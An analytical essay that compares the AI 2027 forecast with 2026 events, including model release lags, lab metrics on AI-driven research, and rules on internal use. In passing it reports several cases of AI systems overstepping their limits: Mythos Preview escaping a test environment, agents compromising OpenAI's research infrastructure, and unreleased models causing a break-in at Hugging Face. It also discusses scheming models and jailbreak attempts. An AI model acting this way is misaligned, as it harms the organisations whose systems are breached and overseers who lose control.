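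A bigger problem is that the tracker has no status for a failed prediction. OpenBrain never gives a dangerous model to vetted outside companies. If a real lab does, the grader can mark the prediction of secrecy as confirmed, emerging or behind, but not as wrong.

The two-year scorecard of Situational Awareness, from mid-2026, marks three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The scorecard's author also wrote down in advance what would change each verdict. The wrong prediction was that open models would fade and leave US companies with a lasting advantage. By mid-2026 the best Chinese open models were about three to six months behind. This weakens Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the labs, because a rival that can download a nearly equal model a few months later has less need to steal one.

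The grader admitted that the verdict depends on how broadly one reads the prediction, since the very best models did stay proprietary.

Only one of the eight predictions, the government AGI project, is directly about the relationship between labs and the state, and it is still open. The scorecard omits Aschenbrenner's prediction about leaks to China, which had just come due, but hardly anyone outside an intelligence agency could grade it. The scorecard's author acknowledged that concrete, numerical claims are the easiest to grade, so scorecards favour them over strategic ones.

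### Matching passages to events

In its one-year check of April 2026, FutureSearch set quotations from AI 2027 beside recent events and found many of them alarmingly close. It didn't calculate a score, and conceded that it couldn't measure how many of a story's details were right. Such side-by-side comparisons are probably the most persuasive kind of scorecard, but also the easiest to get wrong.

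FutureSearch quotes the sentence about the Pentagon contracting with OpenBrain and labels it "Early 2026," but it appears in the late 2026 section of both the AI Futures Project's text and the copy that Manuel posted on the Effective Altruism Forum with a co-author's permission. FutureSearch matches the sentence to a $200 million contract that Anthropic signed with the Pentagon in July 2025. The contract came a little over six months early by FutureSearch's label, but more than a year early by the actual text. FutureSearch also quotes the edited wording, and a 2025 contract fits that wording much better than it fits the original.

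Another of its quotations, "Model kept internal; knowledge limited to elite silo", is a summary of the January 2027 passage that leaves out who is in the silo. FutureSearch compares it with Anthropic's decision to give Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations. Anthropic kept the model from the public, as OpenBrain does, but it also announced the model and published an account of what it could do, which is close to the opposite of limiting knowledge to a silo. The shortened quotation makes it easy to count the whole passage as a match.

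The grade for Mythos Preview also depends heavily on which sentence of the forecast it is compared with. FutureSearch matches its hacking ability to the late-2025 claim about Agent-1 that training a model to code also makes it a good hacker. The maker of the tracker matches the same ability to Agent-2 in early 2027 and calls it about a year early. The model appeared in April 2026, so it was several months late by the first match and at least nine months early by the second. FutureSearch also compares the model's escape from a test environment with Agent-2's ability to survive on its own, though it says Mythos hasn't reached that level. A grader could easily count the hacking, the escape and the restricted release as separate successful predictions, even though all three come from one model.

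FutureSearch also changes which real company it compares to OpenBrain. It uses Anthropic when discussing Mythos and the first Pentagon contract, but says OpenAI is closer to the fictional lab in its friendly relations with the government. It also compares the fate of a few individuals, OpenBrain's "AI safety sympathizers", to the government's attempt to blacklist Anthropic as a whole. FutureSearch acknowledges the difference but argues that the political logic is the same. That may be true, but a prediction interpreted this broadly is very hard to prove wrong.

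A fairer method would decide in advance which sentence to test, which company it applies to and what counts as a miss, and would count each event only once. Still, the resemblance has some value as evidence. FutureSearch's forecasters found the scenario farfetched in April 2025 and had argued for later dates, so they had little reason to judge it generously. But after a year of events that resembled the scenario, FutureSearch moved its forecast for superhuman coders only one year earlier, from 2032 to 2031.

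### The moving arrival date

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. FutureSearch reports that by January 2026, Kokotajlo's median had slipped to late 2029 and Lifland's to early 2032. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder up to mid-2028, and Lifland's earlier by a similar amount. They revised their dates because the length of coding tasks that AI could finish was doubling every four months, rather than every five and a half as they had assumed, and because newer coding agents had impressed them both. By August, the medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2030 for Lifland, according to Lifland and colleagues.

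The largest change came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. This milestone is more demanding than the Automated Coder. It requires AI good enough that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

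Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7 times (2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.74), which they considered five months ahead of AI 2027. Even Kokotajlo's version of their August model, the most aggressive, had given this less than a 4% chance.

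The estimate is rough, since METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. It is also hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

In nine months, AI's contribution to research went from the authors' worst-scoring category to being ahead of the scenario. Some of that change was presumably real acceleration, but its size also suggests that outsiders had been measuring AI's contribution badly. The February score of 17% now looks like weak evidence.

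In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that people have since shifted too far the other way. He largely endorsed METR's findings at first, but later came to think that more computing power for experiments was a likely cause of the acceleration. He also points out that METR measured progress towards automating AI research. People who expect superintelligence much later often accept that AI research will be automated, but think that a lack of data in other fields will then hold AI back. METR's report has no evidence on whether it will.

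The new dates have limited relevance to the predictions about conduct. METR's estimate bears directly on one of these predictions, that a leading lab would use its internal models to speed up its own research, but it has no bearing on whether that lab hides its models, guards them well or listens to its safety staff.

The forecasts also don't address whether labs or governments will deliberately slow AI development. Since August the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible, and the November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If a lab stopped work because its safety team objected, or the government forced it to wait, AI might arrive years later than predicted without proving the forecast wrong.

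Kokotajlo checks whether events are roughly following the scenario and, if they are, adjusts the scenario's speed. In August he judged that they were, and this moved his forecast about a month earlier. Because the new date depends on that judgment, it can't serve as fresh evidence that events are following the scenario.

If anything, faster progress makes it easier for the predictions about conduct to fail. If Anthropic really was five months ahead of the story in November 2026, it was roughly where OpenBrain is in April 2027. By then, OpenBrain has kept two successive models in-house and China has stolen one of them. If any of this hadn't happened at Anthropic, slow AI progress could no longer explain why.

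## Release records: how long the strongest models stayed unreleased

Anthropic kept one model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public in 2026. Its staff started using the model widely on 24 February, and the public got a model of the same class 105 days later, on 9 June. This resembles OpenBrain's withholding of Agent-2 in January 2027, but it happened much earlier, and Anthropic gave dozens of outside companies access.

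### Short lags before Mythos

OpenAI held models back for longer than this well before AI 2027 came out. *How useful is the information you get*, an essay by Buck and Anders on the blog of the safety group Redwood Research, gives two examples. OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after finishing its pretraining, the long first stage of training. It then kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for about ten months. Buck and Anders count from November 2023, when a project called Q* already existed, to o1's release in September 2024.

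The two figures start from different events, and neither starts from the day staff began using the model. Pretraining ends before a model is ready for ordinary work, and Q* may have been far from a usable model in November 2023. A remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, shows how much the choice of dates can matter. He wrote in January 2025 that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier. Anthropic had released two versions under that name, in June and October 2024, and he didn't specify which he meant. The gap between training and release could have been anywhere from two to nine months.

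Release lags seem to have been short in 2025. According to Buck and Anders, companies now tend to release a model fairly soon after training and evaluating it, mainly because of competition. They doubt that OpenAI could still hold back a leading model for seven months. They also guess that working inside a frontier lab gives a researcher about the same advantage as seeing 2.5 months into the future. That guess covers all kinds of useful inside information, so it isn't an estimate of the release lag. But the advantage would be surprisingly small if labs had routinely been withholding much stronger models for half a year.

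Some delay before release is normal. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) describes labs spending weeks or months testing a model internally and working on it further before possibly releasing it. The AI Futures Project expected a delay of two or three months at any lab, even one that wasn't trying to keep its models secret.

The clearest exception in 2025 was a mathematics model. In July an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI announced the result within days and said it wouldn't release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. Google DeepMind also announced a model that had reached gold. In August it gave that model to a small group of mathematicians and sold subscribers a faster, weaker version.

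### Mythos Preview from first use to public launch

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives the date the lag began, which labs usually don't disclose. Early signs during training suggested that the model was very capable. Before letting staff use it widely, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether it might damage the company's own systems, a check it had never done before. It then made an early version available internally on 24 February. The people who trained and checked the model must have used it before then, so the lag is slightly longer if counted from their first use.

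The public found out by accident. On 26 March, Fortune reported that Anthropic had left drafts about the model in a publicly accessible data store. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said that it wouldn't make the model generally available. Instead, roughly 50 organisations got access through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. (A few unauthorised users reportedly got in the same day.)

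Anthropic attributed the decision largely to the model's hacking ability. Without human help, Mythos Preview could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and work out how to exploit them. Defenders could use this ability to repair software, but attackers could use it too. Anthropic added in a footnote that its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require the restriction. It judged overall that catastrophic risks remained low.

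On 2 June 2026, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it was extending access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. It said a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

A week later, the company launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for its Glasswing partners. The two have the same weights but different safeguards. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said more than 95% of sessions never triggered this. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards in Mythos 5.

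| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since wide internal use began |
|---|---|---|
| Staff start using an early version widely | 24 February | 0 |
| Press reports the leak | 26 March | 30 |
| Anthropic announces the model; about 50 partners get access | 7 April | 42 |
| Anthropic adds about 150 partners | 2 June | 98 |
| Anthropic launches Fable 5 for the public | 9 June | 105 |

The release lag was therefore 42 days for the first partners and 105 days for the public. The second figure measures how long the public waited for Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, because Anthropic never put Mythos Preview itself on general sale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes them as two configurations of a new model.

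Anthropic says Mythos 5 also had "extensive internal use" before its launch, so for part of the spring its staff had a model slightly better than Mythos Preview while the public had neither. Three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended both new models because of a government export-control order, and access returned on 1 July. The gap is 127 days if counted to that date.

A wait of 105 days, about three and a half months, is a little longer than the two or three months that the AI Futures Project treats as ordinary, and it falls within Lifland and Jurkovic's range of about a week to six months for the gap between internal and public models. Anthropic's stated reason for the wait, rather than its length alone, makes the company's behaviour resemble OpenBrain's. Anthropic openly said that it was holding the model back because of what people could do with it.

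Later models in the series don't show the lag growing. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and their *System Card* (2026) gives their knowledge cutoff as June 2026. Because their training included data from June, the released versions were at most 92 days old at launch. An earlier build without that data may have been in use for longer. Fable 5.2 followed ten weeks later, on 9 November.

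### How far ahead the withheld model was

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI estimated Mythos Preview's lead in cybersecurity, the field that had worried Anthropic. It combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

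Mythos Preview's seven-month lead is over the trend line. Its lead over GPT-5.5 is smaller, about four months of normal progress by the central estimates, and the uncertainty intervals overlap. Even so, Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview to be much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, which are attacks that use a known flaw.

Newer, harder tests showed a gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Sceptics had argued that the two were roughly level, because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks and GPT-5.5's launch hadn't caused a catastrophe. Epoch AI found two reasons for the disagreement. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was very close to GPT-5.5, while the Glasswing partners received a much stronger version in April. On many of the shared benchmarks, both models also scored so close to the maximum that the better one could barely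 pull ahead.

This may also affect how to interpret the 105 days, because the version Anthropic's staff received on 24 February was an early one too. If it was similar to the one in those tests, staff didn't start with a seven-month lead, and Anthropic withheld the much stronger version for less than 105 days.

The evidence is weaker for finding flaws than for exploiting them. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and Epoch AI notes that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. When the maintainers of curl, one of the world's most heavily audited code libraries, used Mythos Preview, they got one minor vulnerability and four false alarms.

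OpenAI made the opposite decision and launched the ordinary GPT-5.5, although it also had a special cyber version of the model and its own programme for finding software flaws, Daybreak. If the sceptics were right that the two labs' models were level, danger can't fully explain Anthropic's decision, because OpenAI chose differently with a model that was about as dangerous. But if Epoch AI is right, Anthropic had the more dangerous model and was also more careful.

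Epoch AI's version also fits the mechanism behind AI 2027's predictions, in which a lab can withhold a model only while its rivals are well behind. In their essay, Buck and Anders likewise expected competition to shorten release lags, which could lengthen again if one company pulled ahead. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, so it evidently thought it had some time.

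But it launched Fable 5 only a week after making that forecast, rather than waiting for its rivals to catch up as OpenBrain did with Agent-3-mini.

### Models known only by their results

By the autumn, the labs' strongest models were again unavailable to anyone outside. In November an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. The mathematician had used an unreleased "research" version of Claude, according to Mills (2026) in the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm*. OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts of October 2026 also came from an unreleased model, which Mills credits with helping to produce hundreds of proofs.

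The release lag can't be calculated for either model, because both were still unreleased when Mills wrote on 24 November and the results show only that each model existed by a certain date. The proof doesn't show whether a "research version" is a new generation of model or an existing one that Anthropic had trained further or let run for much longer.

Still, a proof is unusually good evidence that a lab has a strong hidden model, because mathematicians can check it without access to the model. With a benchmark score, they would have to trust that the lab ran the test fairly. But a proof doesn't show how much computing power the model used or how much help it had from people. Because the lab chooses which results to publish, a proof also doesn't show how many other problems the model failed to solve.

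Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models at both as far more powerful than the public ones, and said the companies were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Some employees want to keep future frontier models in-house permanently. The sources are anonymous and many are worried about safety, so they may emphasise the most alarming models. But the proofs also support their claim that stronger models exist.

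The labs have clearly decided that some of these models are worth advertising. They compete for investors, customers and researchers, and proving a famous theorem impresses all three. Anthropic confidentially filed for a stock market listing around the beginning of June and had gone public by the time of Mills's article. A published proof also gives competitors little help in building a similar model. In AI 2027, OpenBrain gives up this publicity by letting only a small circle know about Agent-2's abilities. The scenario seems to have underestimated how much a real lab would want to show off its models.

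A lab gets good publicity from announcing an unreleased model that proves theorems. It has more reason to keep quiet about a model whose main strength is designing better training methods, because competitors would gain more from learning how it worked. Labs can't always choose whether the public learns about an unreleased model. Mills reports that unreleased models were also responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which became public because of the damage.

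### Existence, access and details

OpenBrain combines kinds of secrecy that real labs have practised separately. Real labs have hidden a model's existence, refused access to a model they had announced, or sold access to a model without explaining how they built it.

Anthropic hid the existence of Mythos Preview for 30 days, until the leak. Nobody can know how long it would otherwise have stayed silent, but it was probably planning to announce the model anyway, because the leaked material included draft blog posts and the official announcement came only 12 days later. OpenAI's ten-month silence about o1 is a much better example of this kind of secrecy, and it ended before AI 2027 was written.

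Access is harder to classify because it has become a matter of degree. Mythos Preview went to about 50 organisations and then to about 200, all limited to defensive work. Fable 5 is open to everyone, but some requests go to a weaker model. Anthropic limits direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted users, but every company on its Enterprise plan can use Claude Security, a product that uses the same model to scan code for flaws.

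Buck and Anders expected labs to move towards products like this, partly because finished applications have higher profit margins. They warned that outsiders would then learn less about the underlying models, even if releases came quickly.

The labs tell the public much more about what a model can do than about how they made it. Anthropic published a system card of about 250 pages for Mythos Preview, a model that almost nobody could use. But *Behold Mythos!*, a report by the education company DeepLearning.AI on the June launch, lists the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model), the architecture, the training data and the training methods as undisclosed. In August the Financial Times reported industry estimates of about 8 trillion parameters for Mythos and 5 trillion for Fable 5.

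This kind of secrecy has been growing across the industry. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard led by Stanford researchers, grades AI developers on what they disclose about their main models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, both before Mythos. Some of the index's questions changed between those years, so the scores aren't perfectly comparable. Training data and computing power were among the areas where companies disclosed least.

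| Model | Did the lab hide its existence? | Who could use it? | What did the lab disclose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-2, in AI 2027 | It told few people its full abilities | OpenBrain | Almost nothing to the public |
| OpenAI's o1 | Yes, for about ten months | Only OpenAI, until September 2024 | Little about the training method at first |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | No | Only OpenAI at the time | A contest result |
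| Mythos Preview | Yes, for 30 days, until a leak | About 50 partners, later about 200 | Extensive test results, but not how Anthropic built it |
| Claude version behind the Riemann proof | Not once it had the proof | Anthropic | A proof |

None of the real models matches Agent-2 in every column. The research models come closer than Mythos Preview does, because outsiders have even less information about them.

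### Danger, computing power and advantage

AI 2027 predicts that OpenBrain will cite danger as its reason for not releasing Agent-2, mostly as a cover for using the model in research. Anthropic also cited danger when it restricted Mythos Preview. Outsiders can't read the company's internal discussions to learn whether it had the same private motive, but each possible motive would have led to somewhat different behaviour.

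Anthropic took two steps we would expect if it was worried about hacking. Its terms allowed partners to use the model only for cybersecurity work, and before the public launch it added classifiers to Fable 5 that stopped the model from making any progress on the company's tests of offensive hacking. Participants in an outside bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets past the safeguards, but UK AISI made some progress towards one in a short first test.

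The timing fits less well. On 2 June, Anthropic said that nobody had yet developed strong enough safeguards, but on 9 June it launched Fable 5 with safeguards it called robust enough. It can't have built them in a week, and on 28 May it had told customers to expect models of this class within weeks. Most likely, it lowered one of its requirements. In its June post about Glasswing, it had said that the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise. The ones it launched were strong but imprecise, so they sometimes blocked harmless requests. Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research and labs, admitted this when Nolan (2026) asked about the launch for *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. She said that the company wanted to make the model available safely "as soon as we could".

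Anthropic could have accepted imprecise safeguards earlier, so something besides danger probably influenced the launch date. Nolan points out that the launch came just over a week after the company filed to go public. The planned listing gave Anthropic a reason to want a new product on sale, though the timing alone is weak evidence that it affected the decision.

According to Adepu's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns*, OpenAI gave investors another explanation: Anthropic was short of computing power. OpenAI had an interest in saying this, since it competes with Anthropic for investors' money. But Anthropic's launch terms give the claim some support. Fable 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, which suggests that it was cheaper to run. Anthropic also planned to remove Fable 5 from subscription plans after two weeks and restore it once there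 was enough capacity.

A shortage of computing power probably affected how soon Anthropic could serve millions of people, but it doesn't explain the terms on which the first 50 organisations got access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic was already charging more than twice the later price for the model, and it could have rationed access by letting anyone willing to pay that much use it, instead of banning general use. A shortage also gave it no reason to allow cybersecurity work and forbid everything else.

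There is some evidence, though it is weaker, for the motive in AI 2027, which was to keep the best model for research. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview to themselves for six weeks. When Fable 5 came out, its classifiers blocked hacking and biology, and Anthropic's June system card also lists attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model and work on building frontier language models, such as designing chips or the systems that train a model across many computers. Meanwhile, Anthropic's own staff were using Mythos 5 for research and engineering.

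Anthropic gives a safety reason for the last restriction, saying it worries about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. That may well be sincere, but the restriction also protects Anthropic's lead, and a heading in the same document refers to these as "competitive use safeguards". Anthropic had both safety and commercial reasons for the restriction, so we can't tell from the restriction alone which mattered more.

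Fear of misuse explains the terms of the April restriction better than either alternative. The scenario's cynical reading, that the danger is mostly an excuse, doesn't fit that restriction, because Anthropic shared the model with 200 organisations and sold a version to the public within four months. The cynical reading fits the limits on AI research in Fable 5 somewhat better. Even there, OpenBrain keeps a whole model back to protect its research lead, whereas Anthropic sold the model and withheld only its help with building rival models.

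## Company reports: what labs disclose about using their best models internally

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on how much of their research work they hand to AI. The figures rose steeply over the year and leave little doubt that both companies use their best models heavily in-house, as OpenBrain does in AI 2027. They are much weaker evidence of how much AI has sped up the research, which AI 2027 also quantifies.

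### What the companies count

Anthropic's best-known figure is the share of its code that Claude writes. In a securities filing in October 2026, the company said Claude made over 90% of its code contributions in September. That was hardly a change from earlier figures. The Decoder, a technology news site, had reported a share above 90% before the filing, and Amodei had given a figure of about 90% by January, when Kwon and Casper cited it. Because the share is already so close to 100%, it can barely rise further, even if the models do much more.

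On a newer measure, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) puts "leads" in quotation marks, which seems right because Claude worked under human supervision. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the estimate, so the figure is too high if those models overrate Claude's part in the work.

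The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also proposes measuring how well people oversee the company's agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators about the same access as its internal risk teams so they can monitor the numbers.

OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human intervention, up from 23% in March. Task lengths are estimates of how long a person would need. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

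OpenAI first described its approach in September, in *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI classifier judges whether agents succeeded at each task researchers gave them, leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes. The 46% figure comes from a November sequel with the same title, which used an updated version of the method. OpenAI also cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign. If they learn what agents are good at and give them more of it, the success rate rises even if the agents stay the same. This effect could be large, because success varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model.

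In September, OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. People still set the research priorities, and high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

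Of the measures OpenAI charted, spending on AI, calculated at customer prices, rose the most steeply. The median researcher used a little over $600 a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. At the 90th percentile, daily use rose from about $7,000 to $23,000. OpenAI said that more expensive models and changes in the agents' behaviour could explain part of the rise, along with more activity. A researcher who switched to a model at twice the price would double their spending without getting more done.

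Stix and colleagues cite a 2024 figure that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code. The figure covers all of Google, so it is weak evidence about research at Google DeepMind, and it is too old to compare with the others.

### From faster coding to faster research

None of these figures is the AI R&D progress multiplier. An example shows how little faster coding can do for the pace of research as a whole. Suppose a research project takes 100 days. The team spends 30 of them writing code, 30 waiting for experiments to run and 40 deciding what to try and making sense of the results. (These shares are invented.) AI then makes the coding five times faster, so it takes 6 days, and the project takes 76. The research has become only 1.3 times faster, even if AI now writes every line. In general, if coding takes a fraction *p* of the time and becomes *s* times faster:

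overall speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

Even if the coding took no time, the project would still need 70 days, a 1.4x speedup. To double its pace, the team would have to shorten the waiting or the thinking too.

The example assumes that the team does the same work as before, only faster, but researchers change what they do when code becomes faster to write. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, gave an earlier set of figures, and Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to estimate how much more productive the company's researchers must be if code output has risen eightfold. That increase would be impossible if work other than coding were a strict bottleneck. One reader of his post worked through a case in which coding had taken half of everybody's time, and found that code output could then at most double.

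So Anthropic's staff must be writing code that nobody would have bothered to write before, for instance to test ideas they would once have dismissed after some thought. That extra code has some value, though presumably less per line than the rest. When people can partly replace one kind of work with another, economists often use a simple formula. It gives a speedup of *s* to the power of *p*, or about 1.6 for the project above, which is more than 1.3 but still far below five. Kwa's colleagues at METR don't all accept his assumptions, which is a reason not to rely heavily on any single formula.

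The share of work that AI does has a related weakness as a measure. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog called such measures relatively useless because having AI changes which work a company does. If a lab's staff keep doing the same 100 tasks and Claude takes on 35 small extra ones, Claude leads 26% of the lab's tasks without speeding up any of the original 100.

OpenAI's count of agent time is even easier to misread. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 hours of agent time per human workday, and points out that it doesn't establish a 3.1-fold gain in productivity. Several agents can run at once, and some will duplicate each other's work and do it poorly. Researchers were running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began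 counting in January 2025, but the company also had far more computing power by then.

### The multiplier in 2026

The best evidence about the multiplier at real labs comes from the second half of 2026.

In August, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). This is the company's own judgement. METR (2026) reviewed the research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. It considered the report's staff survey very weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people tend to answer such questions inaccurately. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large speedup well before AI could do the research alone.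 Charnock and colleagues cite another staff figure from Anthropic, a fourfold average productivity gain from Mythos Preview, which deserves similar caution.

OpenAI asked its researchers how much they would give up to keep their frontier coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its headcount. This puts a rough ceiling on how much they think the agents speed them up. A team that lost 30% of both its computing power and its people should still get at least 70% as much done, and losing the computing power alone should reduce output by less than that. If the agents are worth no more than that computing power, they multiply the team's output by at most 1/0.7, or about 1.4. However, the question was hypothetical, and researchers who imagined falling back on last year's agents, rather than on none, would have given a lower answer.

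The main outside estimate comes from METR, and Lifland and colleagues used it to calculate that AI alone had sped up Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times. According to a summary by Globaia, METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks, compared with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. METR's estimate isn't on the same scale as the scenario's multiplier, because it includes progress from buying more computing power, which the multiplier leaves out.

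AI 2027 assumes that computing power supplies half of normal progress. If that is right and AI speeds up only the other half, that half must be running about 2.5 times as fast as before for total progress to reach 1.7 times the historical pace. METR wouldn't be surprised by a total between 1.3 and 3 times the historical pace, which corresponds to a multiplier of roughly 1.5 to 3.8.

| Estimate | Applies to | Multiplier |
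|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | OpenBrain, early 2026 | 1.5 |
| AI 2027 | OpenBrain, end of 2026 | About 1.9 |
| Anthropic's own judgement | Anthropic, August 2026 | Well above 1, below 2 |
| METR, converted to the scenario's scale | Anthropic, October 2026 | About 2.5 (1.5 to 3.8) |
| Implied by OpenAI's staff survey | OpenAI, autumn 2026 | At most about 1.4 |

The forecast looks about right or slightly too low for Anthropic. Anthropic's August statement doesn't contradict METR's estimate, since the range is wide and two months passed between them. The figure for OpenAI is lower, but the methods differ so much that the gap may not be real.

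### Checks before staff use a model

Stix and colleagues warned in April 2025, the month AI 2027 came out, that labs would use their most advanced systems internally with hardly any rules. They worried most that a lab would use a scheming model, one that covertly pursues goals its makers didn't intend, to work on its own successors. They recommended that labs test for scheming before internal use, decide who may use a system and for what, and write a system card before internal deployment as well as before release.

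Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes the 24-hour check that came before wide internal use in February, and Charnock and colleagues cite it as a concrete step that outsiders can learn from. But Anthropic published the card in April, after staff had been using the model for six weeks. The model had also become much stronger by then, so passing the February check was limited evidence about the version staff were using in April.

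OpenAI's closest equivalent to the Mythos Preview card is *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November. It describes a general policy, whereas the card describes what Anthropic did with one model on particular dates. The policy sets out separate safeguards for three stages. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes, closed environments that limit what they can reach. For internal deployment, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely, and for release it adds protection against misuse.

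OpenAI has given more detail about Astra, its strongest model in the summer of 2026. On 20 July, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it meant to release. On 7 August it found early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. From then on, staff could run the model only in more secure research environments. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

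OpenAI lost some research to these restrictions. In the week after 7 August, the computing power used by Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by another 59%. A safety framework that limits what a lab's own staff can do with its best model is a real check on internal use, and OpenBrain has nothing like it in early 2027. But OpenAI acted only after an incident. At the end of September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, saying that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI said it was still building towards full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that other dangerous industries use.

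### What the law requires

By January 2026, California and New York had passed laws that mention internal use explicitly, and the EU had approved a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Kwon and Casper compared them with a federal bill. The main duties were:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Must cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including a model getting round oversight | The same | Must cover the model's whole life cycle |
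| Regular reporting | Confidential summary of internal-use risks every quarter | The same | Detailed report when a model goes on the market, with updates after material changes |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone could die or suffer serious injury imminently | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same case | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

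SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage critical risks if they report concerns. The RAISE Act has no such protection, but it requires large developers to register with New York, so the state knows which companies to contact.

Both state laws define deployment as giving a model to a third party. By that definition, Anthropic deployed Mythos Preview in April, when its partners got access. Staff use in February counted only if it was "extensive". Neither law defines that word, which is the first gap Kwon and Casper found. It could refer to the number of staff, the hours of use or how far the company relies on the results.

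In Europe, it is unclear whether the rules apply to internal use. The EU's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use", and one of its recitals treats a model inside such a system as being on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act probably covers most internal use. But they also say that regulators would mainly get a high-level framework for a model that stays in-house, because the detailed report is due only when a model goes on the market. These readings seem inconsistent, because if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the detailed report should be due as well. Kwon and Casper note that key boundaries are untested.

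They also object that the rules treat a model as a finished product. A lab could assess an internal model in January, then retrain it every day through February and connect it to new tools. By March the model could be much more capable, but if the lab considers each change too small to matter, it does not have to report before the next quarterly summary. The EU code ties new assessments to changes in the model instead of the calendar, but the company still decides whether a change is material.

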